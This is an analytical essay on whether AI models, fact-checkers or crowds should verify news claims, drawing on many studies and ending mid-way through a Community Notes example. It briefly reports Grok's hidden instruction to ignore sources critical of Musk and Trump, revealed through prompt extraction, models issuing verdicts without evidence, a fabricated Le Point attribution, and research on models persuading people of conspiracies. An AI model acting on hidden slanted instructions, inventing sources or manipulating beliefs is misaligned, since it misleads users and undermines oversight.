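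| Model | From memory | With its own web search | With six PolitiFact summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| o1, a reasoning model | 0.38 | not tested | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, a small model | 0.14 | not tested | 0.38 |

All the models did badly when they answered from memory. Models that reason at length before answering scored only 0.06 higher on average than the standard ones. Web search helped OpenAI's models a lot but didn't help Google's, and DeVerna and colleagues describe the overall gain as moderate. The summaries raised almost every model's score to between 0.8 and 0.9.

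The low scores exaggerate how often a model would mislead people. A model that labels a "Pants on Fire" claim "False" is marked wrong on this test, although a reader would still learn that the claim is false. DeVerna and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-3, a much older model, got nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims right when it only had to choose between true and false.

The high scores also overstate the models' ability for a different reason. DeVerna and colleagues built a database of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles, each ending with the words "PolitiFact verdict" and the rating. For each claim, the system retrieved the six closest summaries, and the right one was among them 98% of the time. The model was therefore usually given the answer, and much of its task was to find the matching summary and copy the verdict. The search was also easy because the test used PolitiFact's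 own wording of the claim, whereas a real user might only half remember it. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models' main limitation is access to the right information. The test supports the weaker conclusion that a model can pass on a fact-checker's verdict when it is given one.

That result still supports the view that assistants should relay human checks, and so do the results from the tests with web search. Without the summaries, GPT-4o's search version linked directly to the matching PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers. It cited fact-checking sites more than any other type of source, and PolitiFact, FactCheck.org and Snopes were all among the sites it cited most. Some of its apparent research skill was skill at finding the fact-check. Google's models, which gained nothing from search, almost never cited a web page.

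DeVerna and colleagues also told models to answer "Not enough information" if none of the summaries was relevant. When the right summary was missing, the models often gave a verdict anyway.

All fifteen models date from March 2025 or earlier, and newer ones search much better, so DeVerna and colleagues have only weak support for their suggestion that more capable models may not solve the problem. The test doesn't show how a current assistant would do on its own, and it did not cover breaking news, where there is no fact-check to find.

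### Data voids

A data void is a topic with so little reliable material online that unreliable material dominates search results. The Jepp Hansen story filled one. The researchers Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd developed the idea for search engines, and it applies equally to assistants that search the web.

In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network about a third of the time. Pravda is a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and similar sources. NewsGuard concluded that Russia was "grooming" AI models by flooding the web with falsehoods for them to absorb.

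Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested that conclusion in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* They used 13 prompts: five from NewsGuard's report, three about well-known falsehoods that major outlets had debunked, and five that closely matched obscure details in Pravda stories. They put each prompt to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok several times from Britain and Switzerland, and collected 416 responses. Only 21 responses (5%) supported the false claim. Another 34 figure counts the responses that referred to a Pravda site, most of them without endorsing the story.

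Pravda sites appeared almost entirely in response to the narrow prompts, 20 times for the obscure claims and 14 times for NewsGuard's. If grooming had worked for all kinds of claims, they should have appeared for the famous falsehoods as well. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that the chatbots cited Pravda because there was little else to cite. Their sample was small and covered one day in April 2025, and they could not fully rule out that the models had invented some of the false answers. About a third of the answers that cited Pravda without supporting it presented its stories among "conflicting reports", which makes fabrications seem more credible than they are.

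The grooming and data void explanations overlap, because a propagandist can look for a void and fill it. Sadeghi, who works for NewsGuard, argues that Russian operations do this deliberately. Other governments appear to have tried it. Anika Collier Navaroli's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) describes reports of an Israeli-funded website that posed as an American think tank and published more than half a million words in nine days, apparently to influence chatbots. An advertising firm built the site for nearly a million dollars, according to Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, who investigated it.

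In either case, the solution requires somebody to publish a reliable account of the neglected topic. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search companies work with reputable news organisations to fill voids before anyone exploits them, and warn users when a search runs into one. NewsGuard sells AI companies a feed of debunked claims, so it benefits commercially if they think the problem is serious.

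Newer chatbots handle propaganda better. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard using false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the narratives and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. But because such a test has to use narratives that somebody has already found to be false, it can't show how chatbots handle a claim that nobody has investigated.

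### Who pays for the reporting

If assistants need reporters and fact-checkers, somebody has to pay for that work. A news site earns money when visitors see its advertisements or subscribe. An AI summary can use the site's reporting and remove the reason to visit.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending American searches in March and April 2026 and examined the pages that Google's summaries cited. They found that 50.6% of the 61,212 citations led to a page with display advertising, which is an undercount because they treated every page on social and video platforms as having none. They did not measure lost visits, but they cite a randomised field experiment in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38% and raised the number of searches that ended without a click by 33%. Users in the experiment did not report being more satisfied.

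Estimates of the damage vary widely. Xu and colleagues cite research estimating that English Wikipedia lost about 15% of its traffic. A survey by Digital Content Next, a trade association for publishers, found that visits from Google search fell by a median of 10% over eight weeks in mid-2025, compared with a year earlier. The one-third fall in Google traffic up to November 2025 is much larger, but it covers different publishers and includes every cause of decline. A few small sites have suffered far more. The music site Stereogum blamed AI Overviews for the loss of 70% of its advertising revenue, and the travel blog The Planet D closed after its traffic fell by 90%.

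It is less clear how much of this loss affects verification. In Xu and colleagues' sample, sports accounted for about a third of the cited pages and entertainment for another 17%, while politics, law and government together made up about 7%. Google also showed a summary for only 7.5% of political searches. Losing clicks on sports pages may still indirectly reduce the number of reporters at city hall, because newspapers have long used popular pages to pay for reporting that attracts few readers.

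Publishers had little room to refuse, because during the study the settings that kept a page out of AI Overviews also affected how it appeared in ordinary search results. Xu and colleagues worry about a feedback loop in which publishers do less original reporting, Google's summaries rely more on user posts, the summaries get worse, and publishers have even less reason to invest. They have not shown that this is happening, and in their data the summaries cited user posts far less often than the ordinary results did.

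Licensing payments are the obvious remedy, and some publishers receive them. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024 that its owner, News Corp, could receive more than $250 million over five years from OpenAI, partly in credits for OpenAI's products. In 2025 the *Journal* reported that the *New York Times*'s agreement with Amazon was worth $20 million to $25 million a year, about 1% of the newspaper's revenue. Both companies have large archives and can afford to sue. Few fact-checking organisations have such a deal, although most let AI crawlers collect their work.

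Fact-checkers are in an awkward bargaining position. If they block AI companies' crawlers, they can sell access to their work. But if Wack and colleagues are right, assistants would then give worse answers about the fabrications that fact-checkers exist to stop. An organisation with a public mission will find that hard to accept, and AI companies can take advantage of that reluctance. Navaroli wants journalists to work with technology companies while continuing to fight for pay and credit, and calls this "one of my most controversial opinions". This approach seems reasonable, though it gives the companies no reason to pay.

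### Few checks, late checks and distrust

Critics object that fact-checkers cover very little. PolitiFact's archive from 2007 to October 2024 held 25,224 claims, about four a day. Xu and colleagues extracted 98,020 factual claims, nearly four times as many, from the AI Overviews they collected in 40 days. The comparison is a bit unfair, because most of those claims concerned things like match results and Oscar winners, which don't need a fact-checker. But certified fact-checkers had also apparently not covered seven in ten fabrications from known influence operations, which is harder to excuse.

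The best reply is that assistants let each fact-check reach more people. Few people read any given fact-check, and those who do have often not seen the false claim. An assistant can use the same article to answer everybody who asks, and Wack and colleagues found that even one published check could turn a hedging answer into a clear rejection. This makes a fact-check more valuable than it used to be, but it doesn't help with claims that nobody has checked.

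Fact-checks also arrive late. They can reach an assistant through its training data or through search. Training takes months, so it helps with old fabrications that keep coming back. Search can work within days, as it did for the Ryanair picture, but a rumour may do most of its damage in the first few hours, when an assistant has no verdict to relay. Wack and colleagues count an unclear answer as a failure, which is fair for a fabrication that researchers have already exposed, but "unconfirmed" would be the right answer for an hour-old rumour. Assistants that only relay fact-checks would therefore have to withhold judgement when there is no fact-check to relay, and the models that DeVerna and colleagues tested were poor at this.

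The hardest objection is that many people don't trust fact-checkers. When Meta ended its American programme, Mark Zuckerberg called them "too politically biased". The sources that OpenAI's models cited in the PolitiFact test give critics some support. Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that nearly 99% of these sources had a good reliability rating from NewsGuard, but that they leaned left overall, even without PolitiFact. DeVerna and colleagues measured the lean by which party's supporters had shared each site on Twitter. This measure describes a site's audience, so an accurate site that Republicans avoid would also count as left-leaning. A conservative reader may still distrust an answer that cites such sites.

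Distrust extends beyond fact-checkers. In a March 2026 YouGov poll for Full Fact, British adults were more likely to distrust than trust every institution they were asked about as a source of accurate information, except government department websites. Only 20% trusted AI tools, so it is not clear that handing verification to an AI assistant would solve the problem.

Governments can also exploit the fact-checker label. Asmolov (2026), in *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order*, describes authoritarian states adopting the form of fact-checking for their own purposes, and expects generative AI to make this more common. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, for example, a website called War on Fakes published pro-Kremlin claims in the style of fact-checks. An assistant that relays any page that gives a verdict would relay those too. Certification by the International Fact-Checking Network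 offers some protection, but an AI company that relies on it lets a private American body decide whose verdicts count.

An assistant could avoid part of this problem by relaying the evidence along with the verdict. Someone who has never heard of NewsGuard, or dislikes it, can still understand that the Danish military denied having an instructor called Jepp Hansen, and can ask the military directly. Certified fact-checkers already have to document their evidence, so it is available. DeVerna and colleagues did not test the effect of evidence alone, since every summary they supplied also contained PolitiFact's verdict. Repeating the test without the verdicts would show how much of the checking a model can do once people have gathered the facts.

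## The view that the assistant should verify

An assistant that only relays fact-checks has nothing to relay for most claims. The first argument for having it check those claims itself is the volume of demand. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) uses a database of about 118,000 English-language fact-checks that 39 accredited organisations published between 1995 and 2025. In eight months of 2025, users of X (formerly Twitter) asked AI assistants for nearly 1.7 million fact-checks.

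People make those requests publicly on X by replying to a post and tagging Grok, X's built-in assistant, or Perplexity's account. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted an average of about 7,000 a day, compared with roughly four fact-checks a day from PolitiFact. Some requests are jokes and some concern the same post, so there are fewer separate claims, but no fact-checking organisation could come close to answering them all. Grok's median reply in early 2026 took 59 seconds. The service isn't free to run, and X now limits replies to paying subscribers at busy times, but each answer costs far less than paying a reporter for an afternoon.

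Fact-checkers also tend to pick claims that look false, which leaves out people who doubt something true. Only 8% of the verdicts in Wack and Warren's database are "true". They also collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026 that contained phrases such as "is this true". Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 of the posts they analysed and rated 51.4% of those true. That figure depends on Grok being right. On a sample of 600 requests, Perplexity agreed with about four in five of Grok's true and false verdicts, and using its judgements instead gave 50.2%. Someone who wrongly dismisses an accurate flood warning is also misinformed, and an assistant can tell them the warning is accurate.

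A third of the people who use chatbots for news already ask them how reliable a source is. Newspapers can't easily offer this service because, as the Reuters Institute points out, readers may be sceptical of a publisher that judges its competitors. Most AI companies don't run a newspaper, though they have other interests, including licensing deals with some publishers.

### Starting with a chatbot

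Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, told Huo he now prefers to start with chatbots or Google's AI Mode when he needs sources outside his own field. One reason is that they sometimes assess who is making a claim. When asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT answered that the numbers appeared to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts and that nobody had publicly audited them, which a reader would have had to work out from a list of links.

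Another reason is that an assistant can check sources in languages the user would not think to search. Caulfield had come across a conspiracy theory whose only debunking was in Turkish, and the chatbot found it and summarised it for him. But Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* reports that six chatbots, tested on same-day news in six languages, were least accurate in Hindi. Huo reports research showing that models gave more favourable answers about China's leaders when asked in Chinese than in English, so an assistant that reads more languages also takes in more propaganda in those languages.

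Caulfield advises asking for what he calls a "second whack". After the first answer, he tells the chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again and write a summary, and he finds that the second answer is usually better. This is one expert's experience, not a measurement, but if a second look does help, the company could make the chatbot take it before showing anyone an answer.

Verifying claims would make answers slower, and companies have learned that people dislike waiting. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the time one of its models spent thinking at the standard and light settings because users preferred faster responses, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Newspapers skimped on checking because of deadlines, and AI companies face similar pressure to answer within seconds.

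### Grok as a public fact-checker

"Is this true" was the most common single message to Grok in the six months after it joined X, according to Indicator's *Grok, is this true?*, but verification is still a minority use. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) used a language model to sort 169,137 exchanges from spring 2025 by purpose. They found that 17.8% asked for verification and 36.6% asked for general information. Renault and colleagues put fact-checking at 7.6% of interactions, but they counted English-language requests and used a different method. Most people in Bobek and colleagues' sample called on Grok only once, and its replies usually reached few people beyond the person who asked.

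Renault and colleagues compared the two assistants' ratings of 100 posts with those of professional fact-checkers. Grok's bot on X agreed with the professionals 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the professionals agreed with one another 64% of the time. Versions of Grok that developers can access directly did better, and the gap between them and the professionals was not statistically significant. A later version of the study, which Wack and Warren cite, covered 188 posts. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

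On posts like these, one version of Grok differed from a fact-checker about as often as another fact-checker did. That is a respectable result, but it compares only ratings, and a published fact-check also sets out evidence that other people can challenge. The result is also weak evidence about the worst cases. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) found that Grok gave contradictory answers about an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, sometimes within the same minute, so whether people who asked about the video learned that it was fake was partly luck. Indicator's *Who gets Grokked the most* suggests that Grok may be right more often than wrong over many posts, but strongly advises against relying on a single answer about fast-moving news or war footage.

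In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies.

### Newsroom norms as rules for models

If the assistant is going to verify claims, it needs something like a reporter's working rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (updated August 18, 2026) and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describe how the companies want their models to behave, but they cover everything from coding to medical questions, so they treat news only in passing. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025) comes much closer to a code of journalism. The EBU released it with its study of assistants' answers, and it lists 38 ways an answer can fall short.

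The last column gives one possible test for each norm.

| Norm | OpenAI and Anthropic | EBU/BBC toolkit | Possible test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find the first-hand source | Use reliable sources; distrust poor websites | The cited page must contain the claim | Did the system open the original before naming it? |
| Corroborate independently | General rules on evidence | General rules on sourcing | Count the separate origins behind each key claim |
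| Check date and context | General rules on accuracy | Current facts, correct order of events, no material omissions | Ask about facts that changed last month |
| Attribute | General rules on honesty | Right speaker, exact words, a link that works | Trace every quotation to its source |
| Separate fact from opinion | Take an objective view; be balanced on contested questions | Label opinions and name who holds them | Supply an interview and see whether the speaker's name survives |
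| Say what is unconfirmed | Express uncertainty; deal with unsupported premises | Convey the right degree of certainty | Compare stated confidence with later findings |
| Seek the accused party's answer | Agents act only as the user has agreed | Include important viewpoints | Check for published denials; log any requests for comment |
| Correct errors | Be honest about mistakes | No specific rule | Report an error, then ask again |

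The companies' rules are strongest on uncertainty. OpenAI's August update clarified how its models should handle questions with false or unsupported premises, and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Anthropic wants Claude's confidence to match the evidence. It also wants Claude to source and check facts as an exemplary journalist would when it is helping a journalist, but that rule doesn't cover a reader who asks about the news.

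Corroboration gets the least attention, although reporters would rank it near the top. Of the toolkit's 38 faults, the closest to a lack of corroboration are citing too few sources and presenting agency copy as a broadcaster's own reporting. An answer could avoid all the other faults and still rest on one unchecked story.

A model may not follow a written rule. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* treats the Spec partly as a target, and Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, released tests of how well OpenAI's models meet it. Similar tests would suit the toolkit's norms, and some could be quite mechanical. For example, Copilot told a BBC evaluator that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC page from 2006. A program could catch errors like that by comparing the page's date with the sentence's tense.

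### The Le Point story

When NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots, one question was whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment there in 2025. Meta AI attributed the claim to a report by the French magazine *Le Point* and described what had "been reported". *Le Point* had never published the story. Someone had made a video impersonating the magazine, and pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread it.

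A reporter who wanted to cite *Le Point* would have caught this by searching the magazine's site for the article and finding none. An empty search doesn't prove the article never existed, since publishers sometimes delete or move articles, but it is reason enough not to name the magazine as the source. A developer could add a rule that the system may write "according to *Le Point*" only after retrieving a page from *Le Point* that contains the claim.

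Corroboration would have helped only if the system traced the story to its origin. A search would probably have found several websites telling the same story, and a system that counts pages would treat them as support for one another. They all went back to a single video, so a system that counts origins would have found only one source. Finding the origin is harder than counting links, but copied wording and publication dates are strong clues.

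Meta AI named a source, as a careful writer would, but this made the answer worse because the forgers had faked the name. "Some websites claim" would have been vaguer but less misleading. Yezza and colleagues require attributions to be accurate, but a test that checks only whether an answer names a source would have given this one full marks.

The story was a plain factual claim about a recent year, so neither checking the date nor separating fact from opinion would have exposed it.

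Meta AI found no official French or Ukrainian confirmation of more than 20,000 illegal stays, but its answer mentioned this only in the sixth paragraph, under the heading "Context & caveats", and again at the end. A reader who stopped after two paragraphs would have believed that a respectable magazine had broken the story. Morgan Wack, of the Wack and Warren study, told Huo that such caveats are better than nothing but questioned how much they excuse after repeated falsehoods. Newspaper editors have a similar rule about putting doubts near the top of a story, and a test could record which paragraph contains the first warning.

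The warnings are the right strength if the assistant is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often its claims turn out to be true. Suppose an assistant states 90% confidence in 200 claims and 150 of them prove true. Its accuracy on those claims is 75%, so it is 15 points overconfident. It states 60% confidence in another 100 claims and 60 prove true, so there its confidence is exactly right. Weighting each gap by its share of the claims gives (200/300) × 0.15 + (100/300) × 0 = 0.10. Engineers call this average the expected calibration error. To measure it for breaking news, a tester would have to record the assistant's answers in the first few hours and grade them once the facts were settled.

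A low calibration error isn't enough. Grok rated about half of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample true, so an assistant that called each one 50% likely to be true would have almost no calibration error, but it wouldn't help readers tell which posts were true. Vague answers are also a problem. Grok gave mixed verdicts on 20% of the posts it answered about. In the sample that Wack and Warren checked, Perplexity could resolve 167 of these mixed cases, and it judged 100 of them accurate.

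Users don't much like caveats either. In March 2026 OpenAI responded to feedback by announcing an update to ChatGPT's fast model that would cut "unnecessary dead ends, caveats" and other interruptions. Many caveats are unnecessary, but a company that removes them because people find them annoying may also remove some useful ones.

### Checks that require a phone call

Most of these norms require the assistant to read more carefully. Seeking the accused party's answer takes more than reading, because the answer may not exist until somebody asks for it. Finding a first-hand or independent source can too, since sometimes the only way is to interview a witness or obtain a document that nobody has put online. An assistant confined to the web could find a denial that *Le Point* had already published, but it could not get a new one.

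It is now technically possible for an assistant to contact sources to check a claim. AI agents can fill in forms and send email, and Google has offered a search feature in which an automated voice phones local shops to ask about prices and stock. Calling a ministry about an accusation is more delicate, because the call reveals that somebody is asking and repeats the accusation to whoever answers.

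OpenAI's rules for agents, which it added in September 2025, let an agent act only within limits that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to. The agent should also minimise and disclose actions that it can't undo. It could email *Le Point* if the user wanted it to, but a user who asks a passing question about Ukrainian soldiers has hardly authorised it to write to the French interior ministry.

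An assistant can read at great scale, but a press office can't answer every assistant whose user has heard a rumour. It would be sensible for the AI company to ask once, publish the reply and use it in every answer. The company would then be running a small newsroom, because somebody would have to make editorial decisions about which rumours justified an enquiry, how long to wait for a response and what to do if none came.

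### A company that decides what is true

Critics of AI verification worry most about the power it would give a single company. If an assistant with hundreds of millions of users rated claims as true or false, that company's mistakes and preferences would reach all of them.

An incident with Grok, an assistant made by a company Elon Musk owned, shows how this could happen. In February 2025, users discovered that its standing instructions told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The company said an employee had added the line without approval, and removed it. That one sentence was enough to tilt Grok's answers on a political question, and it came to light only because users got Grok to reveal its instructions.

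OpenAI has acknowledged a related worry. It says it doesn't train models to decide for themselves which instructions serve society because doing so would leave the company "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Judging facts is less fraught because facts can be tested, but many public disputes mix factual and moral questions.

Defenders can reply that refusing to verify doesn't remove the company's power. The company still decides whose claims its assistant relays, even if it relays only fact-checkers. Leaving a claim unchecked is also a choice, and it usually favours whoever published most. The practical issue is whether outsiders can see how the company uses its power. Published rules help because critics can check the assistant's answers against them.

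Competition between assistants is a partial safeguard, because no single company is settling these questions yet. Grok and Perplexity gave the same evaluation of a post 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one called it true and the other false. But Renault and colleagues found that people asking Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and that the reverse was true of Perplexity. In their experiment, Americans' responses to a Grok fact-check split along party lines when they knew that it came from Grok. Competing assistants could each end up trusted by only one party.

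The assistants' verdicts divided along party lines less than their users did. Both assistants rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often, as professional fact-checkers and crowds had in earlier research, even though Grok's users leaned Republican. This suggests that, in 2025 at least, Grok's verdicts did not simply reflect its users' political views.

The best protection is still evidence that users can check, and Grok usually didn't provide it. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4% of its answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches, and the rest gave a verdict with no evidence.

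## The view that users and crowds should check

Even when an assistant shows its evidence, someone has to check it. Some people think readers should do this, individually or together, and that companies should only supply the sources.

This view is attractive because no single organisation has to win everyone's trust. A reader who dislikes PolitiFact and doubts Grok can look at the evidence and decide for themselves. A reader who gets it wrong misinforms only themselves, whereas a central arbiter's mistake reaches everyone who relies on it. Readers can also use knowledge that no assistant has, such as the colour of the water from their own tap. They know which questions matter to them, so they can spend an hour checking a claim about a cancer treatment and ignore a celebrity rumour.

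AI companies present their products as suited to checking by users. Perplexity calls its answers verifiable because they include links, and ChatGPT displays a notice that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. Such a notice takes the company almost no effort and moves part of the responsibility to users, which is fair only if they can and do check the answers.

### Lateral reading

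Checking an unfamiliar web page usually means leaving it to see what others say about it, a habit called lateral reading. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford University identified it by watching 45 people (historians, professional fact-checkers and Stanford undergraduates) evaluate websites. The historians and students tended to stay on the page and be influenced by features such as its logo or domain name. The fact-checkers soon opened new tabs to find out who was behind the site.

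In one task, participants compared the websites of the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for children's doctors, and the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that broke away over adoption by same-sex couples. The fact-checkers quickly worked out which was which, but most of the students judged the breakaway group's site more reliable.

People can learn the habit. In a study published in 2022, Wineburg and his colleagues trained teachers in one city's high schools to give six 50-minute lessons on it. Among the 499 students in the study, those who took the lessons improved more at judging online sources than students in matched classes. But the students knew they were supposed to evaluate something, so the study can't show whether they did the same at home on their phones.

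Shorter lessons may help too. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) reports a trial of brief instruction in the tactics people use to mislead. The trial measured the gap between how believable participants found true claims and false ones. This is a better measure than belief in false claims alone, because a lesson that made people doubt everything would not widen the gap.

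Searching online can also make people more likely to believe false news. In five experiments published in *Nature* in 2023, Kevin Aslett and colleagues found this effect among people who searched to evaluate false articles, especially when the search returned poor sources. Even careful readers will do badly in a data void, where few reliable sources exist.

An assistant can do some of the lateral reading itself, as when ChatGPT told Caulfield that the petition figures came from Chinese state media. But the user then sees only the assistant's account of what other sources say, and has to decide whether to check that too.

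### How often people check

In the 2026 Digital News Report, 4% of respondents in 27 markets said they always or often click through to news sources from a chatbot, compared with 19% from search and 17% from social media. The 4% is a share of everyone surveyed, though many reports have treated it as a share of chatbot users. Only 9% of respondents use chatbots for news, so about four in nine of those users say they always or often click through. Because both figures are rounded, the true share could be anywhere from 37% to 53%.

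The Reuters Institute also asked people why they click. Among chatbot users who click through, 51% want more detail, compared with 59% of search users and 60% of social media users. Chatbot users are more likely than the others to click to verify the news or learn about its source. This is encouraging for those who want readers to do the checking, though people who use chatbots for news tend to follow it closely and may check more than most.

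People also tend to overstate their good habits, and figures from other surveys are lower. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports an Ipsos survey for a British publishers' association in which 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in an answer, and 34% said the same of a Google search with an AI summary. The publishers have an interest in showing that chatbots keep readers away from their sites.

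Browsing records are better evidence. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults through March 2025. When a Google results page had an AI summary, they clicked a source cited in the summary on 1% of visits and an ordinary result on 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits. They were also more likely to stop browsing after visiting a page with a summary.

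Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of question than for others, which could have produced the difference. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the same records and found that the gap remained after they accounted for the length and form of the query and for each person's habits. They collected the results pages in April, after the searches were made, and counted only the first three links in each summary, so the 1% is probably a little low.

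*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports the randomised experiment that Xu and colleagues cite. The 1,065 American participants installed a browser extension that hid Google's summaries from some of them for two weeks. On searches that would normally trigger a summary, people clicked 0.61 ordinary results per search when the summary was hidden and 0.38 when it was shown. Links in the summaries made up for little of this drop, since they produced only about 8% of all clicks. People who clicked after seeing a summary spent no longer on the page than other people did.

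In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) used American desktop records from October 2024 to July 2025. Users visited an outside website from 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. About three-quarters of the households that used ChatGPT never followed a link from it in those ten months. The monthly rate for ChatGPT rose from about 2.6% to a peak near 6.7% as OpenAI gave more people access to web search.

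These figures measure visits rather than checks. Many ChatGPT sessions involve drafting an email or fixing code, where there may be no source to open. Many of the clicks that Google's summaries removed probably came from people looking for an answer rather than testing one. The 5.4% doesn't contradict the four in nine, because the survey asked about news and the browsing records cover everything.

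The closest thing to a direct test is *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), which asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, without telling them to look at the references. Students clicked ChatGPT's references most often, but only about 12% of the time. Their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even with systems whose references were poor. This is weak evidence, because the sample was very small and a question about why leaves change colour gives people little reason for suspicion. But even when asked to assess accuracy, the students mostly relied on whether the answer sounded right.

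### What people learn without checking

If assistants' answers are mostly right, people can learn from them without opening any links. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, tested this on 1,147 people in Britain. Participants rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy. They then researched two of these topics with either a chatbot or a search engine and rated the statements again.

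Chatbot users and searchers both came to believe true statements more and false ones less, by almost the same amount. The estimated difference between the two groups was 0.02, compared with 0.26 for the effect of doing any research. The 95% interval for the difference between the groups ran from −0.09 to 0.13, so a modest advantage for either method is still possible. The chatbot users took about 18 minutes and the searchers about 20. In a further experiment, the researchers instructed a chatbot to flatter participants' existing views or to argue for one side, and the results hardly changed.

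This was a short test on four well-covered subjects, with 2024 models that mostly could not search the web. It shows that relying on a chatbot was no worse than searching for yourself on questions like these, but it provides little evidence about new rumours. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a summary from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body where most of the researchers work, still advises people to check other sources where they can.

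Experiments on AI fact-checks show what happens when the assistant is wrong, and the early results were discouraging. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024), 2,159 Americans saw 40 political headlines, some with fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5. The model identified 90% of the false headlines but only 15% of the true ones, and was unsure about most of the rest. Its fact-checks did not help people tell true headlines from false ones, but human fact-checks did. That result is now mainly of historical interest, because the model was so poor at recognising true news.

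He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, used GPT-5.1 with web search to build a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot, each restricted to different news sites. Both labelled between 80% and 91% of headlines correctly. The 705 American participants rated their trust in each headline from 1 to 5, talked to a chatbot about it and rated their trust again. One group used both chatbots, and a second group chose one.

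| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, both versions | Change in trust, chosen version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True, chatbot right | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False, chatbot right | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True, chatbot wrong | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, chatbot wrong | +0.45 | +0.27 |

When the chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, people's trust in the headline fell by about as much as it rose when the verdict was right. The chatbot's political leaning made little difference, although 89% of liberals and 64% of conservatives picked the version on their own side when they had a choice. Every participant could have checked the verdicts, because the chatbot showed its sources with a preview of each article. The same people rated each headline before and after using the chatbot, and no comparison group rated it twice without one, so part of the change may come from participants doing what they thought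 the researchers expected.

Language models can persuade people of both true and false claims. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), people who received tailored replies from a bot moved further towards the truth than a control group did. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that models can also move people away from the truth.

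Relying on an assistant might also weaken people's own judgement. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), Rani, Danry and colleagues had 67 people judge news items over a month, with and without a chatbot's help. Participants were 21% more accurate with the chatbot, but when they judged new items alone straight after using it, they did 15.3% worse in week four than at the start. The sample was small, and participants judged only a few items in each session. Their accuracy before each session's conversation with the chatbot did not change significantly, so the 15.3% drop is weaker evidence of a lasting loss of skill.

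### How Community Notes works

Readers can share the work, so that one person's check serves everyone who sees the claim. The best-known system for this is Community Notes on X, which Meta copied for its own platforms. Volunteers write notes on posts they consider misleading, and others rate the notes helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X's algorithm selects notes that people who usually disagree with each other find helpful, because a simple vote count would favor the larger political side.

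In simplified form, the algorithm predicts each rating as *m* + *g* + *h* + *v* × *w*. Here *m* is the average of all ratings, *g* is how generous the rater tends to be, *h* is how helpful the note seems to raters of all views, *v* is the rater's viewpoint, and *w* is the note's. The algorithm works out these viewpoints from patterns in the ratings, without asking anyone about politics. Under X's published design, a note appears when *h* reaches about 0.40.

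Suppose 80 raters have viewpoint +1, 20 have viewpoint −1, and all are equally generous. A helpful rating counts as 1, an unhelpful one as 0, and the average *m* is 0.25.

| | The 80 raters | The 20 raters | Plain vote | *h* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Note A | All find it helpful | None find it helpful | 80% | 0.25 |
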